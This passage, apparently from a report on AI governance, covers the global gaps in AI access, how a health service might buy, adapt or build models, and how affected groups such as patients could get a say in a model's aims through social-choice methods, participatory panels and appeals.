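The city hospital may have the skilled staff, computers and digital records to train a model, jointly or alone, and so be able to choose the model's target, groups and threshold. If the rural hospital has none of these resources, it must accept what someone else chose.

### Computing power and AI use by country

The research group Epoch AI estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI chip clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had about a tenth. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data center capacity, according to the World Bank's October 2026 article *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. The region's capacity per person is about a thirtieth of the world average, and only 5% of its data centers are suitable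 for AI.

A country without data centers for AI work can rent computing power abroad. But *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), notes that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centers that other organizations use for AI work. A hospital there that rents computing power therefore usually depends on a foreign company and the government that regulates it.

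AI use is less concentrated than computing power. Microsoft estimates that 64% of working-age people in Singapore used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 41% in South Korea, 33% in the United States and 25% in Japan, as reported in IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). South Africa's share was 23% in the first quarter, according to IT-Online.

Average use was 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, up from 27.5% and 15.4% a quarter earlier (Microsoft, 2026). Use grew by about 5% in both regions, so the ratio between them hardly changed. The gap grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, which news reports described as a widening divide.

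The poorest countries are much further behind. Low-income countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026). Fewer than half the people in these countries have electricity and about a quarter have internet access, according to the bank's *World Development Report 2026*. For many of these countries, whether a clinic can run a model at all matters more than which model it chooses.

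### Languages that cost more and work less well

Language models read text in fragments, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. According to the World Bank's report, models trained mostly on Latin scripts tend to split other scripts into many more fragments, which can lose some of the meaning. Most software stores an English letter in one byte but a Hindi or Thai character in three, so a model with few fragments for a script may need several of them to read one character.

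Suppose the health service wants to translate discharge instructions into group B's language, and a page in that language takes four times as many fragments as the same page in English. If the provider charges by the fragment, the page costs four times as much. The model can also process only a quarter as much text at a time.

Better language coverage seems to increase AI use. Microsoft, which sells AI products, attributes faster growth in use in Asia early in 2026 partly to AI's improving abilities in Asian languages, but many other things changed at the same time. Companies have less reason to improve coverage of languages with few speakers. Developers in Southeast Asia released 35 language models for the region between 2020 and 2024, some of which handle more than ten local languages.

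### Four ways to get a system

| Route | Cost | Local fit | Local control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a finished service | Low at first, then a continuing fee | Depends on whose data the vendor used | Little beyond the contract |
| Adapting an open model | Staff, local data and some computing power | Often good, if the original model learned something relevant | Full control of the adapted copy, but not of how the original was made |
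| Training with similar institutions | Shared, but with added coordination | Good if the partners' patients and aims are alike | Shared, with each partner keeping its records |
| Building from scratch | From almost nothing to many millions of dollars | Potentially the best, if there are enough local data | The most, though the chips may still be foreign |

Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Adapting such a model can be cheap because a developer doesn't have to change all the weights. One common method, low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. If a layer has a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the method can represent the change as the product of two grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. The developer then trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many.

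More ambitious adaptation takes more people and data. The developers of Latam-GPT, a language model for Latin America, trained Meta's open Llama 3 on large amounts of new text. The project involved nearly 200 professionals and more than 60 institutions in 15 countries.

Building a large language model from scratch costs far more than adapting an existing one. India's government gave the company Sarvam AI access to more than 4,000 advanced Nvidia chips for six months. That is at least 17 million chip-hours, or about $35 million at a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, not counting salaries and data. Sarvam released two models in February 2026.

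The follow-up program needs only a model that predicts relapse from a few dozen features. An ordinary laptop can train it, so computing power is no obstacle to building it locally. The health service is more likely to lack group B records and someone to maintain the model.

The choice also depends on the number of patients. Suppose a ready-made tool costs $5 per patient, while adapting an open model costs $100,000 a year for staff plus $1 per patient. Adapting is cheaper only above 100,000 ÷ (5 − 1) = 25,000 patients a year. If five similar health services split the staff costs equally and each spends another $10,000 a year on coordination, each has fixed costs of $30,000, and the threshold falls to 30,000 ÷ 4 = 7,500 patients a year per service.

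### What a community gives up on each route

A community that is missing from a model's training data could share its records with a large developer. Molamohammadi and colleagues argue that people must then give up control of their data to be included. They compare this exchange, which may look voluntary, to colonial agreements that mostly benefited the stronger side. Their examples include datasets collected in Africa to address poverty and other local problems. People from outside the continent often led the discussion of those problems.

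They add that sharing may not produce a better model, because a large model may memorize a small, unusual dataset instead of learning patterns that apply to new people. They are more favorable to pooling among equals, such as local farmers who agree on what they need and own the data collectively, though they warn that these arrangements can be hard to govern.

A contract can reduce the loss of control by limiting what the developer may do with the records. But the health service can't easily check whether the developer complies, and deleting the records doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them.

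Adapting an open model lets a community keep its data, but the community still depends on a wealthy organization to build and release the original model. If the original task has little in common with the local one, what the model learned earlier can make it perform worse than a model trained only on local data. Molamohammadi and colleagues note that nobody can reliably predict how far a large model can adapt, or whether adapting it will be worthwhile.

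Molamohammadi and colleagues are most hopeful about joint training, such as federated learning, because participants keep their records and deal with one another on more equal terms. However, the participants must agree on the model's design, and some forms create a new dependency. In split learning, each participant runs the first layers of a neural network and a shared server runs other layers, so a participant can't make predictions without the server's part of the model. They therefore recommend clear contracts before training begins.

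The health service has to weigh these risks against the harm of having no system. A rural hospital that refuses every imported model to keep control may end up with no system for its patients.

### The Southern African miners' X-rays

South Africa's former gold miners are a difficult population for imported models. Many inhaled silica dust, which can scar the lungs (silicosis) and raises the risk of tuberculosis. Each disease can mask or look like the other on an X-ray. The diagnosis affects a miner's treatment and right to compensation, yet hundreds of thousands of former miners have limited access to screening.

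*The Case for Local AI Development* (Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests of commercial systems on miners' X-rays. The tests measured AUC, the probability that a system ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The best AUC was above 98% when the comparison was with normal X-rays, but 81% when the task was to pick out tuberculosis among patients who had tuberculosis, silicosis or both.

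For their own experiments, the researchers used about 2,000 X-rays of miners from across Southern Africa who had applied to a state agency for compensation. They ran these images through a publicly available model, along with an international tuberculosis collection that had no African patients. They then mapped the images, placing two close together if the model represented them similarly.

On this map, the international images with tuberculosis were well separated from those without it. The miners' images formed their own cluster, with positive and negative cases mixed together. The few international images near that cluster all showed tuberculosis, so the model represented miners without the disease as more similar to international patients who had it than to those who didn't.

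The researchers also found that halving the images' resolution reduced accuracy for silicosis by up to 5%, while accuracy for tuberculosis stayed the same or rose slightly. A developer who cares mainly about tuberculosis could therefore shrink the images to save money without noticing the harm to miners.

Finally, they looked at which parts of an X-ray most influenced three models that detect nodules, which are small spots in the lung. Two of the models had almost the same accuracy, 80.14% and 80.22%, but in the example shown, one focused on the wrong lung and the other on the nodule. The third was 95.46% accurate but focused on a letter "J" printed in the corner of the image. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have chosen the third model.

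The evidence has considerable limits. The map gives no error rate, and maps of this kind can distort distances. Most of the miners' images showed tuberculosis, so there were few negative cases to separate from the positive ones. The labels on these images came from doctors reading X-rays, usually of old and inactive disease, which the international model may not have learned to recognize. The images with the "J" came from an international collection, because nobody had marked the nodules on the local ones. That experiment shows that high accuracy can be misleading, but not that foreign models are especially prone to the problem, since a local model could just as easily learn to recognize the compensation agency's scanner.

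The researchers also had no finished local system to compare with the imported ones. They argue that adapting an international model wouldn't be enough, but they cite other research for this and don't report adapting one to the 2,000 images. The study gives strong reason to test imported models on local patients, but much less reason to think that building locally would work better.

Their economic argument is more convincing. Silicosis is common among miners but relatively rare worldwide, so a company has little to gain from detecting it well, and the work may need public funding. Even so, one commercial system has detected silicosis with reasonable accuracy in this population.

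### The case for importing

Large developers can spend far more than any hospital and most governments. Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, expected the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. Customers anywhere can benefit from that spending for a small fee.

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was also falling, by about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a language that now costs four times as much to process as English would fall to English's current cost in about six and a half months, though any loss of quality could last much longer.

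Falling prices also weaken the case for adapting a model. In the earlier example, if the vendor's fee and the adapted model's running cost both halved, adapting would be cheaper only above 50,000 patients a year, up from 25,000, because staff costs would stay the same. This assumes the vendor passes its savings on. The World Bank warns that customers can become locked into a single provider, and a provider in that position would have less reason to lower its fee.

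Open models give customers an alternative. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. The gap varies by task, and in October Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

For most hospital tasks, a delay of a few months hardly matters. It is less certain that developers will keep releasing strong open models. The World Bank reports that the open share of notable new models fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025. Latam-GPT was built on Meta's Llama 3, but Meta released its more recent Muse Spark as a closed model. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it, but it will gradually fall behind newer models, and switching to one of those means repeating the adaptation and testing.

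If the health service collects a few hundred well-documented local test cases from each group, it can use them to compare every new model, whether bought, adapted or built locally. It should not share these cases with vendors, because a model trained on them will look better in testing than it is.

Benchmarks and prices also don't reflect conditions at the clinic. The World Bank describes a diagnostic tool from Google Health that depended on photographs taken by nurses. Poor lighting made some images unclear, and uploads that took seconds in the laboratory took more than a minute in the clinics. A cheaper or more accurate model would not have solved either problem.

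### Māori data sovereignty in practice

Data sovereignty means that a people governs the data about itself, including who may use the data and for what. Te Hiku Media, a tribal broadcaster in the north of New Zealand, has put this into practice for te reo Māori, the Māori language. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022), a presentation about this work, explains that the broadcaster built its own models because large technology companies did not yet see an economic reason to build them.

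Te Hiku had more than 30 years of digitized recordings, about 1,000 hours of speech. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, Te Hiku builds its models only from material that people contributed with full consent, and the contributors keep ownership. A license forbids anyone to use the tools for discrimination, surveillance or tracking. Kukutai (2024) describes similar licenses for Te Hiku's pronunciation app, its media platform and the interface through which software uses its speech tools. Mahelona also advises communities not to store their data on "free" platforms such as YouTube and Facebook.

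The licenses apply the older principle of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. A guardian looks after something on behalf of others and can't simply sell it. Guardianship suits a language better than individual consent because no single speaker owns the language. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, an article about the broadcaster, relates the broadcaster's work to Māori self-determination, which it treats as a way of life rather than a set of legal clauses.

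*Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's locally controlled speech recognition was 92% accurate and did better than similar attempts by major international companies. That comparison is at least two years old, and imported models have improved a great deal since.

However, the arrangement was expensive. Te Hiku had $15 million in funding by 2022, and few communities have such a large archive. A license also can't physically stop someone from copying recordings that are already online. Te Hiku is addressing the cost through Papa Reo, a seven-year government-funded project. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes the project's aim as a shared platform on which smaller Indigenous communities can make their own speech tools.

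The health service could borrow parts of this arrangement without building a language model. For example, representatives of group B could have the right to approve each new use of the group's records, and any vendor would have to accept the same limits.

### Which route to take, and when to change it

| Route | Conditions that favor it | Signs that it was the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | The task is common, the model passes local tests, and the service can leave the contract | A group's results are poor and the vendor can't or won't fix them, or fees rise because leaving is too hard |
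| Adapting | A strong open model exists, and local staff can adapt and test it | A newer model does better on the local test without any adaptation, or a simple local model does |
| Joint training | Several institutions have similar needs, but each has too few records | One partner makes all the decisions, or a hospital's patients would do better with its own model |
| Building | No existing model covers the need, or control is essential, and funding will last | An imported model does better on the same patients, or nobody maintains the system once the grant ends |

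An institution can choose differently for each system. The health service could train its relapse model jointly with other rural hospitals, since the model is small and group B's records are scarce. For translation, it should probably start with a bought service or an open model and have speakers of group B's language check the results.

Before signing a contract, the service should run the system on local patients without acting on its predictions, and compare them with patients' outcomes in each group. The contract should let the service repeat this test, require notice before the vendor changes the model, and forbid the vendor from training on patients' records without permission. If a vendor refuses local testing, the service should look elsewhere, however well the system performs in other hospitals.

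## Giving affected people a say in values and decisions

Somebody has to decide what the health service's system should aim at, however the service gets it. From the start, the follow-up program has relied on a decision to treat a missed relapse as four times as harmful as an unneeded visit. If a missed relapse is w times as harmful, the service should select patients whose risk is above 1/(1 + w), which is 20% when w = 4. A patient who lives alone might set w at 9, lowering the threshold to 10%. Someone recovering among relatives who dislikes having strangers in the house might set it at 1, raising the threshold to 50%.

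More records would improve the service's estimate of each patient's risk, but they wouldn't establish which w is right. A survey could show how many patients hold each view, but someone would still have to decide how to combine the views. Molamohammadi and colleagues call the choice of objective a societal decision and note that, for example, not everyone prefers accuracy to privacy.

### Labelers who disagree

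Developers of language models face the same problem in their training data, which include people's judgments of whether an answer is safe, offensive or helpful. Most projects ask three to five people about each conversation. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers aimed for roughly equal numbers of raters in each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity.

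Suppose 20% of group A and 60% of group B consider a chatbot conversation unsafe, and group A is 90% of the population and group B the other 10%. Overall, 24% of people consider the conversation unsafe. A majority of three random raters would call it unsafe about 15% of the time, so the label depends partly on luck. With ten thousand raters, the measured figure would be within about a point of 24%, and the majority would always call the conversation safe. Adding raters makes the label less random, but it doesn't settle whether a chatbot should say something that most of group B finds unsafe.

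In DICES, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did on one measure, and white raters did on two others. But the groups were small, with the 12 combinations averaging fewer than eight raters each after the researchers removed 19 people for careless work. The researchers counted giving every conversation the same label as one sign of carelessness, a rule that could also exclude someone who sincerely found every conversation unsafe.

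Group membership explains only part of the disagreement. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that demographic traits predicted the DICES safety ratings only weakly, although age was a strong predictor in a larger toxic-language dataset. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly from the United States and Britain, chose the preferable action in various situations, and their choices were similar across the demographic groups recorded. The health service therefore can't learn what group B wants by appointing one member to speak for the group.

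Averaging people's ratings hides their disagreements. Five ratings of 3 have the same mean as the ratings 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, but only the second set shows a conflict. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) therefore recommends that developers publish each person's judgments. Some developers now replace many human judgments with a language model's. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this moves the decision to that model and whoever writes its instructions.

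### Answers that nobody offered

PRISM, a 2024 dataset, recorded 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people, who chatted with 21 language models and picked the answers they preferred. About 99% of the comparisons were in English. Only one person judged each prompt, so it is hard to tell whether two people disagreed or just asked different things.

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India several answers to everyday requests. Some sets of answers ranged from religious or traditional to secular, and others from favoring self-expression to favoring economic and physical security. Most people's choices averaged near the middle, but in every country a substantial share leaned clearly in each direction. The English answers of 21 language models fell almost entirely on the secular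 and self-expressive side, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

Developers usually ask people to choose among answers that a model has written. If a grieving person wants an answer that mentions faith, but all four options are secular, the dataset can't record that preference. In 60–80% of cases, four answers from one model included no traditional answer, or none that stressed security.

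Zhang and colleagues got more varied answers by telling a model to write four at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. When they fine-tuned models toward a particular value using these sets, the tuned models beat the originals about 70–90% of the time, compared with roughly half the time using ordinary sets. A language model both chose the preferred answers for training and judged the results, so these experiments show that the available answers limit what a model can learn, but not how satisfied real users would be.

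Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree about the same answers.

The service could easily make the same mistake with its follow-up program. If it asks patients to choose only between a home visit and nothing, it will never learn that many people in group B would prefer a phone call in their own language.

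### What a vote leaves out

Suppose 60 people each prefer answer X by one unit of benefit and 40 each prefer answer Y by three. X wins a vote but produces half as much total benefit as Y would, 60 units instead of 120.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models on preferences, has a related weakness. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that scores each answer, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that with enough data and a flexible reward model, the scores rank answers as the Borda voting rule does, by how often each beats a randomly chosen alternative.

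The result can depend on how many versions of an answer are on the list. With only X and Y, X wins 60% of comparisons. If Z, a slightly worse paraphrase of Y, is added, X still beats each of the others 60% of the time. Y beats X 40% of the time but beats Z every time, for an average of 70%, so Y now wins although nobody has changed their mind. A less flexible reward model can even rank an answer below one that everybody likes less.

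### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much benefit training can lose in this way. An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case value of

average benefit under the best possible policy ÷ average benefit under the policy that the method learns

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people might get half of what they could have had.

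The loss depends on how people choose. Gölz and colleagues assume that someone who gets benefit u(X) from one answer and u(Y) from another picks X with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−β(u(X) − u(Y))</sup>)

Benefits are scaled to run from 0 to 1, so in the example three units become 1 and one unit becomes 1/3. A higher β means that people choose their favorite more reliably. With β = 3, a member of the minority picks Y 95% of the time, while a member of the majority picks X only 73% of the time. The majority's more frequent slips show that its preference is weak. With β = 9, almost everyone picks their favorite, so the choices no longer show how strong each preference is.

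| β | Share of choices that go to X | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF if the model can change freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 51% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 9 | 57% | 4.5 | 20 |

The third column comes from the formula (β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>)/(1 − e<sup>−β</sup>), and the fourth is its square. The proof that no method can do better when each person makes one comparison uses a small minority with a strong preference. In an example with β = 5, 5% of people get a benefit of 1 from answer X and nothing from any other answer. Everyone else gets about 0.02 from each of the other answers and nothing from X. Each answer in a pair is then equally likely to be chosen, so the data can't distinguish X from the rest, although X's average benefit is about 2.5 times as high.

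Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. Instead of scoring answers, it looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a majority of comparisons. RLHF can do far worse when developers also require the model to stay close to its earlier version, as they usually do, because its distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, people mostly compare two answers with a third that the model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons and ranks the first two answers in the wrong order, even though they are the only ones that matter.

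That example depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) shows that when the two match, RLHF can be nearly as good on average as the best possible model, and that the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Together, the two papers suggest that diverse preferences alone don't make RLHF fail, and that developers should collect comparisons of their own model's answers.

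Both papers judge a model by its average benefit, a standard that people who care about minorities may reject. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's benefits ranks the first answer higher (2 × 2 = 4 against 3 × 1 = 3). One comparison per person doesn't give enough information to apply such a rule, because an indifferent population can produce the same responses as one split between strong opposing views. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish them.

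### One answer, a mixture or several

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that when one model serves everyone, average benefit is the natural target. MaxMin-RLHF (2024) instead maximizes the benefit of the group that benefits least, which applies the worst-group idea to preferences. Developers can also build a model whose answers vary with the user. The table applies these options to the 60 people who prefer X and the 40 who prefer Y, assuming that people get no benefit from the answer they like less.

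| Policy | Benefit per X supporter | Benefit per Y supporter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X for everyone (majority vote) | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| Y for everyone (highest average) | 0 | 3 | 120 |
| X 75% of the time (best for the worst-off group) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75 |
| X 60% of the time (highest product of benefits) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 84 |
| Each group gets its own answer | 1 | 3 | 180 |

All the rules except the vote and the last row depend on knowing how strongly people feel, which gives people a reason to exaggerate. Letting a randomly chosen person decide, a rule known as random dictatorship, removes that incentive and in this example chooses X 60% of the time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as its main example of a method that people can't manipulate by misreporting their preferences.

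Separate answers are clearly best in the table, but people belong to several groups at once. Ten overlapping groups could produce 1,024 combinations, each with too little data. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one policy that combines what it has learned about each of a user's groups. With enough comparisons, it achieves the lowest guaranteed distortion in every group at once. To reach the same precision, a group that makes up 1% of users needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10%.

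An experiment tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. In the worst-served group, the method's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. That group therefore got roughly 93% of the benefit of its best single mix of coffees, instead of 78% under Nash learning. Coffee is an easy case because one person's choice doesn't affect what anyone else drinks.

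The service can let each patient choose between a visit and a call, but many decisions in the follow-up program must be the same for all patients, such as the number of nurses and the division of places between the two hospitals. Asking patients what they want would be better than guessing from their ethnicity. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes PAL, a method that can learn a new user's preferences from a few examples, which avoids some of that guessing.

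### What participatory projects have changed

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how stakeholders built a rule for deciding which organization should receive each food donation from 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit. The nonprofit's staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organizations compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, poverty and other features. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices. For every new donation, each model ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combined the rankings.

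Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave 46% of the weight to staff, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. In a replay of past donations, the resulting rule sent more food to poorer areas without noticeably longer trips. The rule produced recommendations, and a dispatcher made the final choice.

In 2023, the Collective Constitutional AI project, run by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers kept statements that had support across the main opinion groups and trained an experimental model on them. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and was about equally capable. The project had a much smaller effect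 on the deployed system, because Anthropic added only one of its principles, on disability rights, when training Claude 3.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a similar exercise on the company's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts and explained their choices. All had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model that applied the existing rules. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

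Researchers and a reasoning model turned these gaps into proposals. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final proposals with participants, and acknowledged that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough. The 80% figure should also be interpreted cautiously, because OpenAI chose the prompts and the ranking model had been trained on human preferences.

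OpenAI later published the criteria that participants had written or rated. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a full version, with about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and a core version that keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. In a follow-up with 982 people, each version predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time, and the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time.

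One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. The core version contains neither criterion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives in the participant pool. The full version at least lets a reader see whose views the core version leaves out.

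### Consultation, shared decisions and vetoes

These projects gave people different amounts of power. In a consultation, people advise and the organization decides, as in OpenAI's program. In a shared decision, participants' votes help determine the result under rules the organization has accepted in advance. *WeBuildAI* came close to this, although the staff had nearly half the votes and made the final decision. A veto lets people stop something without having to design an alternative. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has roughly this power through its licenses, which let it refuse uses of its recordings that it considers harmful.

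Beretta and colleagues describe models of democracy that help explain what each way of giving people a say leaves out. Liberal democracy adds up individual votes, deliberative democracy asks people to reason together about the common good, and republican democracy gives them the power to challenge those who govern. A survey of preferences resembles liberal democracy, but respondents can't discuss the issues with each other or challenge the result.

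The main criticism of participatory AI is that it can make a decision look legitimate without giving participants any power over it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues called this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). An organization can choose the questions, pay the participants, interpret their answers and ignore the ones it dislikes, yet still claim to have consulted them. That claim may make it harder for people who object later to be heard.

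Defenders can reply that advice sometimes changes decisions, as it did at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that published answers let outsiders see where a company departed from them. A company also has information that participants lack. In its review, for instance, OpenAI considered whether looser rules could enable mass manipulation, a risk that is hard to assess by judging one answer at a time.

This reply justifies consultation as a way to find mistakes, but not calling the result a public decision. The health service can avoid the problem by saying beforehand which kind of power it is offering. If it has already signed a contract that fixes the threshold, it should not hold a meeting about the threshold.

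### Who turns up, who pays and who loses the vote

An open evening meeting at the city hospital would attract people with time, transport and confidence. If 5% of the 900 patients in group A and 1% of the 100 in group B came, the meeting would have 45 people from group A and one from group B.

Choosing people by lottery helps but is not enough. A random panel of 20 would include two members of group B on average, with a 12% chance of including none. The service can reserve seats, but if only 5% of invited group B patients accept, inviting all 100 would fill five seats, probably with people unlike the 95 who refused. Visiting patients at home, providing interpreters and asking why people refuse are likely to help more than sending more invitations.

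Participants also need payment, or only people who can afford to volunteer will stay. Zhang and colleagues' annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour. Paying a panel of 20 people $30 an hour for six three-hour meetings costs $10,800, plus travel, childcare and interpreters. The health service should provide the money, since it benefits from the work. An independent body, such as a patients' council, should choose the members and pay them, so that the service can't drop its critics.

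Under majority rule, if a panel has 18 members from group A and two from group B, group B can lose every vote on which the groups differ, even when everyone attends. Requiring a majority within each group would protect group B, but it would also let group A block extra places for group B. It seems better to give each group a narrower veto, over new uses of its own records.

Another option is to give every member 100 points to divide among, say, 20 decisions. If the 18 members from group A spread their points evenly, they put a total of 90 on each decision. The two from group B can each put 50 on the decision they care about most, such as the one about interpreters, and win it by 100 to 90. The fixed total limits exaggeration, because putting more points on one decision leaves fewer for the others. Group A can still win if its members care enough to concentrate their points too.

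Some protections should apply whatever the panel prefers, such as the service's minimum true positive rate of 70% in every group.

### A procedure for the follow-up program

The service should first list everyone the program affects, including people who never use it. Patients the model does not select have the most to lose. The list should also include relatives, who provide care when no nurse comes, and the nurses who make the visits. Some sick people in rural districts never reach a hospital, so they don't appear in any records. Local clinics and community organizations can help find them.

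The service should then publish which decisions are open. The panel can decide how to weigh missed relapses against unneeded visits, whether to count days at home as well as readmissions, whether the model may use ethnicity within the law, and how to divide places between the hospitals. A vote can't settle whether the scores are calibrated, because that is a factual question. The service should describe the panel's choices by their consequences. "Would you accept 30 more unneeded visits to find 20 more relapses?" is easier to answer than a question about w.

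Panel members should hear from the people who built the model and from its critics, and be able to add options. Before the vote, each member should privately record which option they prefer, how strongly and why. The final report should break down the vote by group and hospital, and include a statement written by the losing side. For example, if two rural members object that visits arrive too late to help, the service may need to know this a year later.

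The service must also commit to following the panel's decision before the panel meets. For example, its board could promise in writing to adopt any threshold the panel chooses between 10% and 30%, and explain that it can't afford the visits a lower one would require. If the service later departs from the decision because of a new law or an unexpected danger, it should publish the reason within a month and return the question to the panel. Any vendor contract has to let the service change the threshold, so the panel should meet before the service signs one.

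### Appeal and withdrawal

A panel's general rules will still lead to bad decisions for some patients. Each patient should be told that a model helped decide who gets a visit, which facts it used, and how to ask for a review. Relapses happen within a month, so a six-week review would come too late. A nurse who didn't make the original decision could answer within two days, and a few visits could be kept in reserve for successful appeals.

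EU data protection law gives people a right to human review mainly when a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly serious effects. If a nurse approves every selection, that right may not apply, so the service should promise a review anyway.

Appeals can also widen the gap between groups. In the original test, the model passed over 738 patients in group A, of whom 36 relapsed, and 84 in group B, of whom 40 relapsed. If 5% of these patients in group A and 1% in group B appealed, the nurse would review about 37 patients from group A and one from group B. The service should therefore also review patients who haven't appealed. A random quarter of the 84 patients in group B would include about ten who were going to relapse.

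A patient should be able to withdraw from the model without giving up care, so a nurse should still assess whether they need a visit. The service should also leave the patient's records out when it next retrains the model, and tell the patient when that will be. If many people in group B withdraw, predictions for the rest may get worse. The service should explain this honestly and investigate what has gone wrong if many people do withdraw.

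The panel should also be able to suspend the whole system, for instance if the true positive rate in any group is clearly below the minimum. The threat of suspension won't be credible unless the service has a substitute ready.

### Judging whether people had a say

The number of participants says little about their influence. An outside reviewer should look for evidence of the following kind.

| Question | Good evidence | Warning sign |
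|---|---|---|
| Could participants change the result? | A dated list of the service's plans before and after, with a reason for each rejected proposal | The contract predates the first meeting |
| Who took part? | Invitations, attendance and dropouts for each group and hospital | Only a total |
| What happened to dissent? | Vote counts and a statement by the losing side | A report that mentions only consensus |
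| Did the service keep its promise? | The running system uses the threshold and outcomes that the panel chose | Nobody outside the service can inspect the settings |
| Do appeals work? | Appeals, successes and waiting times for each group | Few appeals from the group with the most missed relapses |
| Can people leave? | Patients who withdraw get as many visits as others with similar needs | Patients who withdraw get none |

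To judge how much influence a panel of affected people had, a reviewer should concentrate on decisions where the panel and management initially disagreed. The number of proposals adopted can mislead, because a service may have asked only easy questions or had a good reason to reject a proposal. If management got its way in every disagreement, the panel was only consulted, even if the service described its role differently.

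After a year, the service should show the panel how many relapses the program found and missed in each group, and how patients felt about the visits. Members chose the weight w before anyone had seen its effects, and some may now choose differently.
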